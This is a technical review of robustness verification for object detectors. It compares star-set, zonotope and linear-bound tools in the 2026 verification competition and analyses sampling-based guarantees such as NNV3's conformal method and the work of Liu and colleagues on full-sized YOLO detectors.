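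For invented objects, Liu and colleagues leave out suppression and require every candidate that can reach the minimum confidence to have an IoU of at least τ with some true box. This is sufficient because NMS never adds boxes, but it is strict, since B fails the test at τ = 0.5 even if A always suppresses it.

### How earlier work avoided NMS

Cohen and colleagues avoided NMS by verifying networks that return one box, as did Elboher and colleagues. Brückner and colleagues check the top-scoring box, which is a useful substitute for the final list because no other box can outrank it, so NMS always keeps it. If every box that could score highest is good and has enough confidence, a good box for the object will remain after NMS, provided that the check and NMS rank boxes by the same score. This argument works for only one object per image, since the top box can show only one.

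Ladner and colleagues report that on the competition's YOLO benchmark, the best tool, α,β-CROWN, proved 66 of the 72 properties and no tool found a counterexample. The benchmark stops at the raw outputs, before NMS, so none of these proofs rules out the exchange of A and B. The star-based tool NNV has no NMS step either. The layers that Tumlin and colleagues list for it include convolution and several kinds of pooling, but not NMS or attention.

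### Detectors that need no NMS

YOLO26 can return its boxes without NMS, and DETR (short for "detection transformer") learns to produce one box per object. Without NMS, a good box with enough confidence usually reaches the user whatever its neighbours' scores. If B's score overtook A's, the user would see a duplicate but would not lose the object. A verifier could therefore drop the condition on rival boxes and check only the network's output and any cap on the number of boxes, such as YOLO26's limit of 300.

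DETR appears to have no published proof of robustness. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Detection Transformers* (2024) finds that even basic attacks fool it, and that images made to fool one variant often fool others. Recent verification work has concentrated on detectors that use NMS, such as YOLO versions 3, 5, 8 and 11, which Liu and colleagues tested.

DETR replaces NMS with attention layers, which create other difficulties for verification. An attention layer computes a score for every pair of positions in the image, turns the scores into weights with softmax, and uses the weights to average information from the positions. If a detector divides a 640 × 640 image into 32 × 32 pixel squares, it has 400 positions and 160,000 pairs.

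Each score is a sum of products in which both factors depend on the image. Verifiers bound such products above and below with planes. If x and y lie between −1 and 1, then xy ≥ −x − y − 1 and xy ≥ x + y − 1. At x = y = −1, the first bound is exact and the second is 4 too low. At x = y = 1, the reverse is true. Since neither plane is best everywhere, *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) combines two such planes, and a ReLU can express the larger of the two.

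*Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) computes the exact minimum of a softmax-weighted average when each score lies in a given range. The minimum occurs when positions with values below some threshold have their highest scores and all others have their lowest. Only the threshold is unknown, so 16 positions require checking at most 17 cases instead of all 65,536 combinations of highest and lowest scores. No method can give a tighter bound from separate score ranges alone. *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* (2026) preserves the dependencies between softmax outputs by using polynomial zonotopes, which extend zonotopes to curved sets.

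Verification can be feasible even for large networks that use attention. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports a running time of about 18 seconds per sample for GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters. However, GPT-2 predicts words rather than boxes, and the running time does not show how large a change the proof covers.

The competition's attention benchmark, a more direct measure for images, uses two classifiers with two and three layers, at ε = 1/255. It leaves out problems that a simple method can prove or an attack can refute. α,β-CROWN proved 123 of the 200 properties (62%). On convolutional classifiers with 17 and 19 convolutional layers, under the same limit of 100 seconds, it proved 127 of the 167 properties that it did not refute (76%). The attention networks were harder to verify despite having far fewer layers, though the benchmarks also differ in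 other ways.

Another tool, ACT, reported that it had proved all 200 attention properties. There is reason for caution, because ACT settled only 49 of the 200 problems on the convolutional classifiers and was penalized for ten answers elsewhere in the competition. No tool produced a counterexample on the attention benchmark, so all 200 answers counted as correct under the competition's rules. The benchmark's designers warn that it may not expose unsound verifiers, because they had removed most problems with known counterexamples.

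## How large a detector can be verified

Full-sized YOLO detectors usually take images of 640 × 640 pixels. Tools have verified only much smaller detectors against noise on every pixel. The YOLO network in the 2026 verification competition takes images of 52 × 52 pixels. The runway network of Cohen and colleagues takes 256 × 256, but it has only six layers, and its proofs cover noise of at most a fifth of a grey level. Image size only partly explains whether a proof is feasible, and the number of trained parameters, the usual measure of a network's size, is a poor guide.

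### Memory and linear programs

A star set stores its centre and each of its directions as a full copy of a layer's values. At the usual four bytes per number, a star with m directions in a layer with N values takes

4 × N × (m + 1) bytes

Suppose the first layer of a network for 52 × 52 colour images has 16 channels and keeps the same resolution, so that N = 43,264. Independent noise on all 8,112 input values gives the star 8,112 directions and a size of 1.4 gigabytes. If 10,000 of the layer's ReLUs are unstable, the triangle relaxation adds 10,000 more directions, and the star grows to 3.1 gigabytes. Most teams in the competition used a graphics processor with 24 gigabytes of memory.

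Time is also a problem, because finding the exact input ranges of those 10,000 ReLUs requires solving 20,000 linear programs. Each has more than 8,000 variables, and the programs for the next layer each have more than 18,000.

A 640 × 640 colour image has 1,228,800 values. If each has independent noise, the star needs about 6,040 gigabytes of memory before the first layer is applied. Liu and colleagues write that even basic bound propagation may need more than 5,000 gigabytes for a YOLO network with this input. They do not derive the figure, but a dense matrix with one row and one column per input value is about that large.

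Other methods need far less memory. Plain intervals store two numbers per value, or about 10 megabytes for the input, but their bounds are so loose that they certified no images in the tests of Cohen and colleagues, even on very small networks. A verifier can also compute its bounds for a few neurons at a time, which saves memory but takes longer. Near the start of a convolutional network, most entries in a star's directions are zero, because each pixel influences only a small neighbourhood. The developers of nnenum, a star-based tool from Stony Brook University, used these zeros in 2026 to reduce the memory that convolutions take.

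The perturbation set matters as much as the image size. A brightness change has one free parameter, so its star starts with one direction and takes about 10 megabytes even at 640 × 640 pixels. The star then grows with every unstable neuron.

### The effect of unstable neurons

The competition's Relusplitter benchmark reuses networks and properties from older benchmarks, but rewrites each network to have more unstable neurons. This makes verification harder without changing what the network computes.

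A small example shows how this is possible. If a ReLU's input z always lies between 1 and 3, the ReLU is stable and outputs z. The expression

ReLU(z − 2) − ReLU(2 − z) + 2

also equals z, but both of its ReLUs are unstable. At z = 2, the triangle relaxation allows the expression to take any value from 1.5 to 2.5. A verifier must accept this error or split.

The benchmark's designers allow three times as long for the rewritten problems. Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN settled all 120 problems in the benchmark, some of which use original networks, and that NNV settled 57.

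### Why parameter count misleads

VGG-16, the competition's largest image classifier, has 138 million parameters, and α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties. Fifteen took between 9 and 26 seconds each, and the other three took between 1,051 and 1,103 seconds each. The perturbation sets ranged from one pixel to the whole image, so the slow problems are presumably those in which many pixels change.

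Changing one pixel affects only a minority of the neurons in VGG-16. The first layer has 64 channels and uses 3 × 3 filters, so each pixel influences 9 × 64 = 576 of the layer's 3.2 million neurons. The affected area widens in later layers, but if the change is small, few of the affected neurons become unstable.

Parameter count is also misleading because convolutions reuse their weights. VGG-16's first layer has only 1,792 parameters for those 3.2 million neurons. Doubling the height and width of the image would quadruple the number of neurons without adding any convolutional parameters.

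The attention classifiers in the competition have between 68,000 and 76,000 parameters, at most about 1/1,800 as many as VGG-16. Yet α,β-CROWN proved only 62% of their properties, partly because the classifiers use attention and partly because every value in the image can change in those problems.

### Detectors in the 2026 competition

The competition included thirteen tools. The organisers ran them on rented machines of equal cost, and ten teams chose one with a graphics processor. Each benchmark could take at most about six hours, with a few exceptions. The best tool on each benchmark received 100 points, however many problems the benchmark contained, and speed earned no extra points.

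The α,β-CROWN team built the main detection benchmark. They replaced YOLOv2's backbone, the part that extracts features from the image, with a much smaller network. They then trained the detector on adversarial images, with a penalty on the absolute values of the weights. Both choices probably help verification, since large weights widen the bounds at every layer.

The benchmark has 72 problems with an average time limit of five minutes. No tool refuted any of them:

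| Tool | Main method | Proved | Undecided |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| α,β-CROWN | Linear bounds with branch and bound | 66 | 6 |
| Vibecheck | Linear bounds, zonotopes, stars and branch and bound | 64 | 8 |
| NeuralSAT | Logical search over ReLU states, with bounds | 64 | 8 |
| PyRAT | Zonotopes with branch and bound | 50 | 22 |
| SuperSimple | Linear bounds without splitting | 8 | 64 |

Two star-based tools, NNV and its Python successor n2v, also entered but do not appear in the results. Ladner and colleagues omit tools that timed out on every problem, so neither seems to have proved anything on this benchmark. CORA and nnenum did not enter it.

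SuperSimple is a deliberately basic tool for comparison. It tries an attack and then computes the same kind of linear bounds as α,β-CROWN, using the same software library, but it never splits a problem. The gap between 8 and 66 proofs suggests that splitting matters a lot for this detector, though some of the gap may arise because α,β-CROWN also ran on a graphics processor and uses further techniques to tighten its bounds.

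The size of this network is uncertain. Ladner and colleagues list it as having between 22,000 and 37 million parameters and an input dimension of 1 to 308. A 52 × 52 colour image has 8,112 values, so the input figure must be wrong. The same range appears in their entry for a benchmark about databases and video streaming, and someone probably copied it from there.

CCTSDB-YOLO, a smaller detection benchmark named after a collection of Chinese traffic-sign images, uses networks with about 100,000 parameters and perturbation sets in which only two numbers vary. Four tools, including NNV, settled all 39 problems, proving 11 and finding counterexamples for 28. NNV can therefore handle a YOLO network when few numbers vary.

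The benchmark from Collins Aerospace, which makes aircraft equipment, has a network with 1.8 million parameters and 1.2 million inputs. The organisers had not yet received a description of the benchmark, but these figures fit a very small YOLO detector for 640 × 640 colour images. Four tools refuted all six properties, and NNV refuted two. To refute a property, a tool only has to find one image that violates it and run the network on that image, so this result does not show that any tool could prove a property of a network this large.

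### Stars and zonotopes beside linear bounds

α,β-CROWN won the competition with 2,344 of a possible 2,400 points in the main track. Of the tools that rely mainly on sets, PyRAT came third, NNV fifth, CORA sixth, n2v eighth and nnenum eleventh. The overall ranking partly reflects how many benchmarks each tool could run. Proofs on individual benchmarks are more informative:

| Benchmark | Inputs that can vary | Problems | α,β-CROWN | PyRAT | NNV | CORA | nnenum |
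| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 186 | 139 | 139 | 130 | 137 | 139 |
| Wear of aircraft parts | 400–800 | 62 | 45 | 45 | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| Camera movement | 5,376 | 100 | 93 | 93 | 92 | 90 | 50 |
| CIFAR-100 | 3,072 | 200 | 127 | 88 | 93 | 0 | – |
| Tiny ImageNet | 9,408 | 200 | 139 | 75 | 80 | 0 | – |
| YOLO | 8,112 | 72 | 66 | 50 | 0 | – | – |
| VGG-16 | up to 150,528 | 18 | 18 | 15 | 0 | – | 0 |

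A dash means the tool did not enter, and a zero means it entered but does not appear in the results. Many of the remaining problems have counterexamples, including 47 for ACAS Xu.

On small networks, the choice of method hardly affects the number of proofs. The camera-movement problems are also easy for most tools, despite their 5,376 inputs, because the camera moves by only about a hundredth of a millimetre and few pixels change much. The differences appear on deeper image classifiers, such as the networks for CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, two collections of small photographs. These networks have 17 or more convolutional layers.

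NNV's totals on those two benchmarks may include results that are not proofs. The tool also has a sampling mode, whose "proved" results hold only with some probability, and Ladner and colleagues do not separate results by mode. On Tiny ImageNet, many of NNV's successful runs took between 30 and 39 seconds, both on problems that α,β-CROWN solved in less than a second and on problems that took α,β-CROWN more than 30 seconds. A fixed number of samples would produce such even times, whereas a star analysis would slow down as more neurons became unstable.

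The top tools ranked similarly a year earlier. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that α,β-CROWN came first and PyRAT third, ahead of CORA, NNV and nnenum. Only seven tools took part, and the main track had 16 benchmarks, compared with 24 the following year, so the difference in scores between the two years does not measure progress. The organisers of both competitions suggest adding benchmarks for year-on-year comparison.

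Some set-based tools gave fewer wrong or unsupported answers in 2026 than in 2025. CORA's count fell from 20 to one, and NNV's from 19 to none. The organisers changed how they check counterexamples between the two years, which may explain part of the drop. nnenum gave 58 such answers in 2026. It solved 78% of the problems correctly on a benchmark of sentence classifiers, but penalties for 54 other answers cancelled almost all its points there.

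### Set propagation on graphics processors

Zonotopes suit graphics processors because moving one through a layer is mostly matrix multiplication, and a graphics processor can handle many zonotopes at once. CORA propagates zonotopes in batches. It also works backwards from the unsafe region to enclose the inputs that could reach it, and discards the rest of the input set. PyRAT's team ran the tool on a machine without a graphics processor in 2025 and on a machine with one in 2026.

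Star sets have benefited less from GPUs. In both years, NNV ran its star analysis entirely on CPUs and used the GPU only for sampling. The linear programs are the main obstacle, because solving each one is a separate search with its own sequence of steps. n2v's developers have begun to solve them in batches.

Competing methods have kept improving. For the 2025 competition, the α,β-CROWN team added Clip-and-Verify, a procedure that removes the parts of a subproblem that already meet the property and uses the smaller remainder to tighten the bounds. The team reports that the procedure reduced both problem size and running time by more than half on one set of control problems.

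Vibecheck, the runner-up in 2026, combines linear bounds, zonotopes, stars and a branch-and-bound solver for graphics processors. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built it in two months with an AI coding tool, Claude Code. Vibecheck received no penalties and settled 3,108 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, 56 fewer than α,β-CROWN.

### What NNV3 can prove with stars alone

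Tumlin and colleagues tested the latest version of NNV with its deterministic star methods in September 2026, on a desktop computer with 24 processor cores and 64 gigabytes of memory. Each problem had a limit of 900 seconds:

| Problems | Stars | Proved | Refuted | Unknown | Timed out | Mean time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ACAS Xu, property 3 (20) | Exact | 8 | 3 | 0 | 9 | 58 s |
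| ACAS Xu, property 3 (20) | Approximate | 10 | 3 | 7 | 0 | 0.7 s |
| ACAS Xu, property 3 (20) | Relaxed | 1 | 2 | 17 | 0 | 0.3 s |
| ACAS Xu, property 4 (20) | Exact | 9 | 3 | 0 | 8 | 84 s |
| ACAS Xu, property 4 (20) | Approximate | 9 | 3 | 8 | 0 | 0.9 s |
| OVAL21 (30) | Approximate | 0 | 10 | 14 | 6 | 33 s |

The mean times must exclude the runs that reached the limit, because nine runs of 900 seconds would alone bring the average over 20 problems to 405 seconds.

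Exact stars proved fewer of the property 3 problems than approximate stars because they ran out of time on nine of them, even though these networks have only 300 ReLUs. Other methods can solve these problems. In the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and Vibecheck each settled all 186 ACAS Xu problems, with a limit of 116 seconds.

OVAL21 is closer to a detector. It consists of small convolutional classifiers for 32 × 32 colour photographs, and approximate stars proved none of its 30 properties. Ten had counterexamples, six timed out, and the approximation was too loose for the other 14. α,β-CROWN settled every problem derived from OVAL21 in the Relusplitter benchmark. The failure therefore appears to come largely from using stars without splitting, although the two sets of problems may differ in difficulty.

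Tumlin and colleagues also tested a small network for handwritten digits with residual connections, which carry values past some of the layers. With relaxed stars, they proved all 25 properties at every noise level from 1 to 8 grey levels, but the time rose with the noise, from 6 to 35 seconds. A commercial tool that uses linear bounds took about 10 seconds at every level. Relaxed stars slow down because more noise makes more neurons unstable and each unstable neuron adds a direction to the star, whereas the linear bounds stay the same size.

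For the competition's YOLO network, Tumlin and colleagues used sampling instead of a deterministic star analysis.

### Training a network to be easier to verify

Developers can also change the network so that existing tools can verify it. Ordinary training uses only the output for each training image, while training with interval bounds replaces each image with a box of perturbed images. It then computes the range of every class score over that box and adjusts the weights to improve the worst result in the range. The trained network tends to have narrow ranges and fewer unstable neurons.

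Suppose that on an unperturbed image, one version of a classifier scores the correct class 3 points above its nearest rival, and a second version scores it 2 points above. Over the perturbation set, the computed lead ranges from −1 to 7 for the first version and from 1 to 3 for the second. Ordinary training would favour the first version because its lead on the original image is larger, whereas training on the worst case favours the second, which a verifier can immediately prove robust because its computed lead stays positive.

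Training with intervals also penalises ranges that look wide only because the bounds are loose. In the two-input network used earlier to compare the set methods, the largest output is 2, but intervals give an upper bound of 4 and zonotopes give 3. Set-based training therefore uses zonotopes. CORA can train networks this way, again with batches of zonotopes on a graphics processor.

The competition includes a benchmark from CORA's developers with nine networks, which share one architecture trained on each of three image collections by ordinary, interval and set-based methods. Tools have only 30 seconds per problem. The best tools proved 25 of the 180 properties and refuted 127, but the published totals do not separate the three kinds of training.

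Another benchmark, the source of the earlier example of the gap between test accuracy and proof, gives a clearer picture of the cost in accuracy. Its developer trained six classifiers with a mixture of attacked images and interval bounds, then ran α,β-CROWN on each with the same limit of 1,000 seconds per image. These are the results for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes:

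| Largest change | Network | Correct on original images | Proved robust | Timed out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 grey levels | Standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| 2 grey levels | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| 8 grey levels | Standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| 8 grey levels | Wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |

Good classifiers with ordinary training get more than 95% of these photographs right. Training for robustness to 2 grey levels therefore lowers accuracy by more than 10 percentage points, and training for 8 grey levels lowers it by almost 40.

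The wide network at 2 grey levels may be more robust than the standard one, even though the verifier proved fewer of its properties. If every timed-out property were true, its share would be 74.6%, compared with 72.6% for the standard network. A developer who picked the network with more proofs would be choosing partly for ease of verification. Proofs also remain slow after this kind of training. Across the study's six networks, 2,994 of 60,000 runs timed out, taking almost 35 days of computing.

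The competition's YOLO network was trained on attacked images and with a penalty on large weights, which may make proofs easier. Ladner and colleagues do not give its detection accuracy, so the effect of that training on accuracy is unknown. *LipSSD* instead uses layers designed to limit how much a small change in the image can affect the output.

*Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) describes how to train and verify a network at the same time with zonotopes. The network is a barrier certificate, a function that separates the states a controlled system can reach from the unsafe ones. Such a network takes only a few physical quantities as input, but a detector that receives a 640 × 640 image would need zonotopes with up to 1.2 million directions during both training and verification.

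## Guarantees from sampling instead of proof

A full-sized detector is too large to analyze with star sets, but it runs quickly. Liu and colleagues ran YOLO11x on a million randomly changed images in about ten minutes using eight graphics processors. Sampling methods can therefore change an image at random thousands of times, run the detector on each version, and estimate the reachable set from the outputs. The estimated set contains most of the possible outputs rather than all of them, and statistical methods can specify the proportion.

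### The two-level guarantee

Chance enters such an estimate in two places. A new random image may have an output outside the estimated set, and the samples behind the estimate may happen to be unusually harmless. A two-level guarantee limits both risks:

P_samples( P_x∼D( F(x) ∈ R ) ≥ 1 − α ) ≥ 1 − β

Here D is a probability distribution over the perturbation set C, F is the network, and R is the estimated set. The inner probability is the coverage, the share of random images whose outputs lie in R. The outer probability is the confidence, the chance that the samples produce a set with at least the promised coverage. (This α is a miss rate and has nothing to do with the weights of a star set.)

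A detector has thousands of outputs, and estimating a separate range for each would require far more samples. Conformal inference, a statistical method for predicting the range of new observations, avoids this by reducing each output vector to one number. VeriVITAL's *Probabilistic Verification Theory*, part of the documentation of the NNV tool, uses the score

R(y) = max over k of |y(k) − c(k)| / τ_k

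where c is the average output over a separate set of training samples and τ_k is the typical size of the deviations in output k (not an IoU threshold). Suppose a network has two outputs with centres 5 and 0.8 and typical deviations 0.5 and 0.1. The output (5.6, 0.75) deviates by 1.2 and 0.5 of these units, so its score is 1.2. If the method chooses a limit of 1.3, the estimated set is the box 5 ± 0.65 by 0.8 ± 0.13.

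To set the limit, the method computes scores for fresh samples, called the calibration set, sorts them, and takes one of the highest. Only this number depends on the calibration set, so the required number of samples is the same regardless of the number of outputs.

Conformal inference is often used with a weaker guarantee, which holds only on average over all calibration sets. For an average coverage of 99.9%, 999 samples are enough, with the highest score as the limit. But the probability that all 999 scores fall below the true 99.9% level is 0.999⁹⁹⁹, or 37%. More than a third of calibration sets would therefore give coverage below 99.9%, and users would not know whether theirs did.

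### Why NNV3 needs 9,230 samples

Tumlin and colleagues use 9,230 calibration samples for 99.9% coverage at 99.9% confidence. This number follows from the binomial distribution if the limit is the second-highest calibration score.

Let t be the score that 99.9% of random images stay below. The limit is too low if it falls below t, which happens when at most one of the m calibration scores lies above t. Each score has a probability of 0.001 of lying above t, so the probability of failure is

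0.999ᵐ + m × 0.001 × 0.999ᵐ⁻¹

The first term is the probability that no score lies above t, and the second is the probability that exactly one does. With 9,229 samples the sum is 0.0010003, slightly too high, and with 9,230 it is 0.0009994. Using the highest score as the limit would require only 6,905 samples, but a single extreme output could then make the set much wider.

The same formula reproduces a guarantee in *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* (Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues, 2025). The paper uses 8,000 samples with one score above the limit, which gives 99.9% coverage at 99.7% confidence.

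### Surrogate, calibration and inflated star

A box around the outputs has the same weakness here as in a proof, because it loses the links between outputs. NNV3 therefore combines sampling with star sets:

1. It searches for a counterexample by running the network on random inputs.
2. It trains a surrogate, a simpler network g that imitates the detector F on the perturbation set. VeriVITAL's *Conformal Prediction Setup* offers a linear surrogate or a small ReLU network.
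3. It computes a star that contains every output of g, with the deterministic methods described earlier.
4. It calibrates the errors F(x) − g(x) on fresh samples, which gives a box that contains most errors.
5. It adds the error box to the star by widening the star in every direction by the size of the box.

The inflated star contains F(x) whenever the error at x lies in the box, so it has the coverage and confidence of the calibration.

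For example, the two-input network from the comparison of set methods outputs ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), which equals x₁ plus the larger of |x₁| and |x₂|. A reasonable linear surrogate is g = x₁ + 0.5, which ranges from −0.5 to 1.5. Its error is never larger than 0.5, and calibration with 9,230 uniform samples would typically set the error limit at about 0.4999. Widening the surrogate's range by this limit gives about −0.9999 to 1.9999, which is enough to establish y ≤ 2.5 with the stated probability. The approximate star gave an upper bound of 3, so it could not prove y ≤ 2.5.

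But the true maximum is 2, at x₁ = 1, which is just outside the estimated range. A tool using that range would report the false property y ≤ 1.99995 as verified. The error is negligible with two inputs because random samples come very close to the worst corner, but they do not with thousands of inputs.

If the surrogate approximates the network poorly, the errors and the error box are large. Hashemi and colleagues tried the method on segmentation networks, which label every pixel of an image. When many pixels could change, training a ReLU surrogate became infeasible, and NNV ran out of time or memory on the surrogate's star.

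Their replacement needs no training. They run the original network on a batch of random images and take the convex hull of the outputs, the smallest convex set that contains them all. The surrogate is the original network plus a step that moves any output outside the hull to a nearby point in it. Suppose a network has one output and the batch gives 2, 3 and 7. The hull is the interval from 2 to 7, so a new output of 7.4 moves to 7, an error of 0.4. If calibration shows that nearly all errors are at most 0.5, the final set runs from 1.5 to 7.5.

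A convex hull is a star set whose weights are non-negative and add up to 1. The hull comes directly from sampled outputs, so its size does not depend on how many pixels change. The method took 18.3 minutes on average for a network with 12.5 million parameters and street images of 720 × 960 pixels.

### Three properties of a small YOLO network

Tumlin and colleagues tested NNV3's sampling mode on the competition's YOLO network. They picked three of the benchmark's 72 properties at random, all with ε = 1/255. The tool reported that all three hold, after 111, 112 and 132 seconds. The team presents the run as a demonstration of feasibility.

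Three successes provide little evidence about the other 69 properties. In the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN proved 66 of this network's properties without sampling. Three properties picked at random have a 77% chance of all being among those 66, so NNV3 probably gave weaker guarantees for properties that α,β-CROWN can prove.

Sampling is more valuable for networks that no verifier can handle, but the inflated star would also be larger for those networks. It needs memory for every output, and each condition on the outputs requires solving a linear program. YOLO26's dense output is 33 times as large as that of the competition's network.

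### Liu and colleagues' method for full-sized detectors

Liu and colleagues bound the outputs with a box instead of using a surrogate. They draw 30,000 random images and record the farthest each output moves from its value on the original image. These distances set the shape of the box. They then draw 5,000 new images and enlarge the box by the smallest factor that makes it contain all the new outputs. As in NNV3, the second batch determines only one number, in this case the factor. A baseline method that estimates a separate limit for each of 25,200 candidates would need 11.6 million samples for the same guarantee.

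The next step checks whether the object survives non-maximum suppression for every output in the box. If the check fails, it returns an output y′ in the box for which the object does not survive, though the network may never produce y′. The refinement step estimates how far y′ is from the nearest real output and removes a ball of that radius from the box.

Estimating this distance is difficult because a detector has so many outputs. Even if the network can produce y′, none of the sampled outputs may be close to it. Liu and colleagues therefore reduce the observed distance considerably. With B for the distance from y′ to the nearest of 2,000 new samples and A for the distance to the farthest, the radius is

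(B − K(A − B)) / (1 + 2K)

or 0 if this is negative. The constant K measures how misleading such distances can be. To find it, the method takes 3,000 outputs that the network really does produce and compares each with ten other samples. If B = 10, A = 12 and K = 3, the radius is only 4/7, or 0.57, although the nearest sample is 10 away.

With one round of refinement, the method has two steps. Each step can miss 0.99% of random images, so together they can miss just under 2%. Their failure probabilities also add up to just under 2%. The method therefore gives 98% coverage at 98% confidence from 37,000 samples per object: 30,000 for the shape, 5,000 for the size and 2,000 for the distance. It reuses earlier samples for the constant K.

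The published formula requires 2,007 samples to fix the size of the box, but the binomial argument above requires only 464. With Liu and colleagues' 5,000 samples, the box misses at most about 0.1% of random images at the same confidence. Their formula for the refinement step limits the miss rate to about 0.17% with the sample sizes they used. Together, the steps support a stronger claim of about 99.7% coverage at 98% confidence.

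### Agreement with a million random images

The experiments covered eight detectors, the medium and large versions of YOLOv3, YOLOv5, YOLOv8 and YOLO11, on 100 COCO photographs with 527 objects. Depending on the detector, the reported running time was between 43 and 147 seconds. Liu and colleagues then tested each object with a million further random images. The counts below follow from their published percentages for four of the detectors at τ = 0.5:

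| Detector | ε | Robust to random noise | Of these, certified | Certified but not robust to random noise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| YOLOv3 | 1/255 | 374 | 358 | 2 |
| YOLOv3 | 2/255 | 365 | 313 | 0 |
| YOLOv5x | 1/255 | 387 | 367 | 1 |
| YOLOv5x | 2/255 | 372 | 337 | 1 |
| YOLOv8x | 1/255 | 385 | 366 | 0 |
| YOLOv8x | 2/255 | 370 | 332 | 1 |
| YOLO11x | 1/255 | 390 | 370 | 4 |
| YOLO11x | 2/255 | 379 | 323 | 2 |

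The method certified most of the objects that passed the random test, and few of the others. Across all eight detectors and both noise levels, 32 of about 5,490 certified detections (0.6%) failed the test.

Liu and colleagues do not say how many failures in a million make an object count as not robust. If one failure is enough, the 32 cases are consistent with the guarantee, which allows up to 2% of images to fail. If the limit is 2%, the guarantee was false for those 32 objects, but they are still within the 2% of cases in which the confidence level allows it to be false.

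More than a quarter of the objects were not robust even to the weaker noise. Random changes of at most one grey level are unlikely to cause that many misses, so the detectors probably missed most of these objects in the original photographs too.

### Whether attacks break certified detections

The guarantee covers random images, so it should agree with tests on them. An attack by projected gradient descent is a harder test. Liu and colleagues ran this attack for 20 steps against each object but did not publish how many certified detections it broke.

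They instead report the average absolute difference between the certified lower bound on IoU and the IoU under attack. Across the eight detectors, this gap is 0.42 to 0.53 at τ = 0.5 and 0.39 to 0.46 at τ = 0.7. They treat a smaller gap as a sign of a more accurate bound, which would be right if the bound always lay below the IoU under attack, as a sound bound must. But an absolute difference does not show which value is lower, and the rest of the evidence suggests that the IoU under attack is usually below the bound.

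The baseline records the lowest IoU of each candidate over a million random images. Liu and colleagues' bound should usually be lower than the baseline's, because it allows for every output in a box around the samples. If the attack's IoU were above both bounds, it would be closer to the baseline's. But it is closer to Liu and colleagues' bound for every detector and noise level, which suggests that it is not above both. In an appendix chart, the values labelled as the certified bound minus the attack's IoU are all positive, which would put the attack's IoU below the bound. These values, 0.07 to 0.16, are much smaller than the gaps in the main results, and Liu and colleagues do not explain the difference.

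If an attack fails to break a detection certified at τ = 0.7, both the bound and the attack's IoU lie between 0.7 and 1, so they differ by at most 0.3. The average gap at this threshold is larger than 0.3 for every detector. Liu and colleagues do not specify whether the averages cover only certified detections. If they do, a rough calculation shows that the attack must have broken at least 13% to 23% of those detections, depending on the detector and noise level.

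Gradient attacks therefore probably break certified detections. With a gap of 0.4 to 0.5, a box with a certified IoU of 0.85 would have an IoU of about 0.4 under attack, which is a miss at τ = 0.5. This does not contradict the guarantee, because the images that an attack finds can make up far less than 2% of the random ones.

Brückner and colleagues call Liu and colleagues' certificates unsound, even for small models. They report no experiment to support this, but they need none if "sound" means valid for every image in the perturbation set. Liu and colleagues do not claim such validity for their full-sized detectors.

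### Why random noise says little about an attacker

A simple calculation explains how a detection can survive a million random changes and still fail under attack. Suppose a detector's score is the sum of all 1,228,800 values in a 640 × 640 colour image, each with a weight of 1 or −1. An attacker who can change each by ε moves every one in the harmful direction and lowers the score by

1,228,800 ε

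Uniform random noise between −ε and ε moves about half of the values in the harmful direction and half in the other, so most of the effect cancels out. Each value contributes a variance of ε²/3, and the standard deviation of the total is

ε × √(1,228,800 / 3) = 640 ε

The worst case is therefore 1,920 standard deviations away. The largest drop in a million random images would typically be about 4.9 standard deviations, or 3,100ε, which is 0.25% of the drop the attacker can cause.

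Now suppose the object disappears when the score falls by 6,400ε, or ten standard deviations. Random noise has a probability of less than 1 in 10²² of causing this, so any sampling method will certify the detection. The attacker needs to change only 6,400 of the 1,228,800 values, about 0.5%, by ε each.

Real detectors are not linear, and some pixels matter much more than others. For a linear score with unequal weights, the ratio between the worst case and the standard deviation is

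√3 × (sum of the absolute weights) / √(sum of the squared weights)

The ratio is 1,920 when all the weights are equally large and 1.73 when only one value matters. For the competition's 52 × 52 network, it can reach 156. The number of values that can change independently therefore strongly affects how informative random samples are. For a change in brightness, which has one free parameter, a few thousand random samples cover the whole range closely.

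Sound proofs are most feasible for perturbations with one free parameter, such as a change in brightness. Brückner and colleagues trained a small version of YOLOv3 with 8.7 million parameters on 128 × 128 runway images, replacing its max pooling with average pooling to make verification easier. They proved that the detection survives every brightness change up to 0.1 for all 50 test images, in 191 seconds on average. For changes up to 0.3, they proved this for 42 images and refuted it for the other eight. Proofs are infeasible for independent noise on every pixel of a large image, so sampling is most needed there, but random samples are also least likely to come near the worst case.

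### The case for random noise

Liu and colleagues reply that they are concerned with realistic disturbances such as sensor noise, which, unlike an attack, is not designed to hide a pedestrian. They consider a network acceptable for practical use if it is very likely to withstand common noise, and point out that demanding robustness to every change often makes a network much less accurate. The classifiers trained for verification lost between 10 and almost 40 percentage points of accuracy, which supports this point.

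Their guarantee also holds for any distribution from which the user can draw independent samples. They tried normally distributed noise, to model sensor readout, and isolated errors in 5% of the values, to model transmission faults. This test used ten photographs and checked that the detector reports no objects that are not there. Every detection that the method certified also passed a million random trials, and the method certified between 86% and 92% of the detections that passed. On 40 images from the group's own autonomous vehicles, with noise of at most two-thirds of a grey level, every certified detection again passed.

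Choosing a different distribution does not solve the problem of attacks. If every value moves up or down by exactly ε at random, the standard deviation in the linear example rises from 640ε to 1,109ε, which is still less than a thousandth of the worst case. An engineer could instead sample images produced by a particular attack, but the guarantee would cover that attack and not a stronger one.

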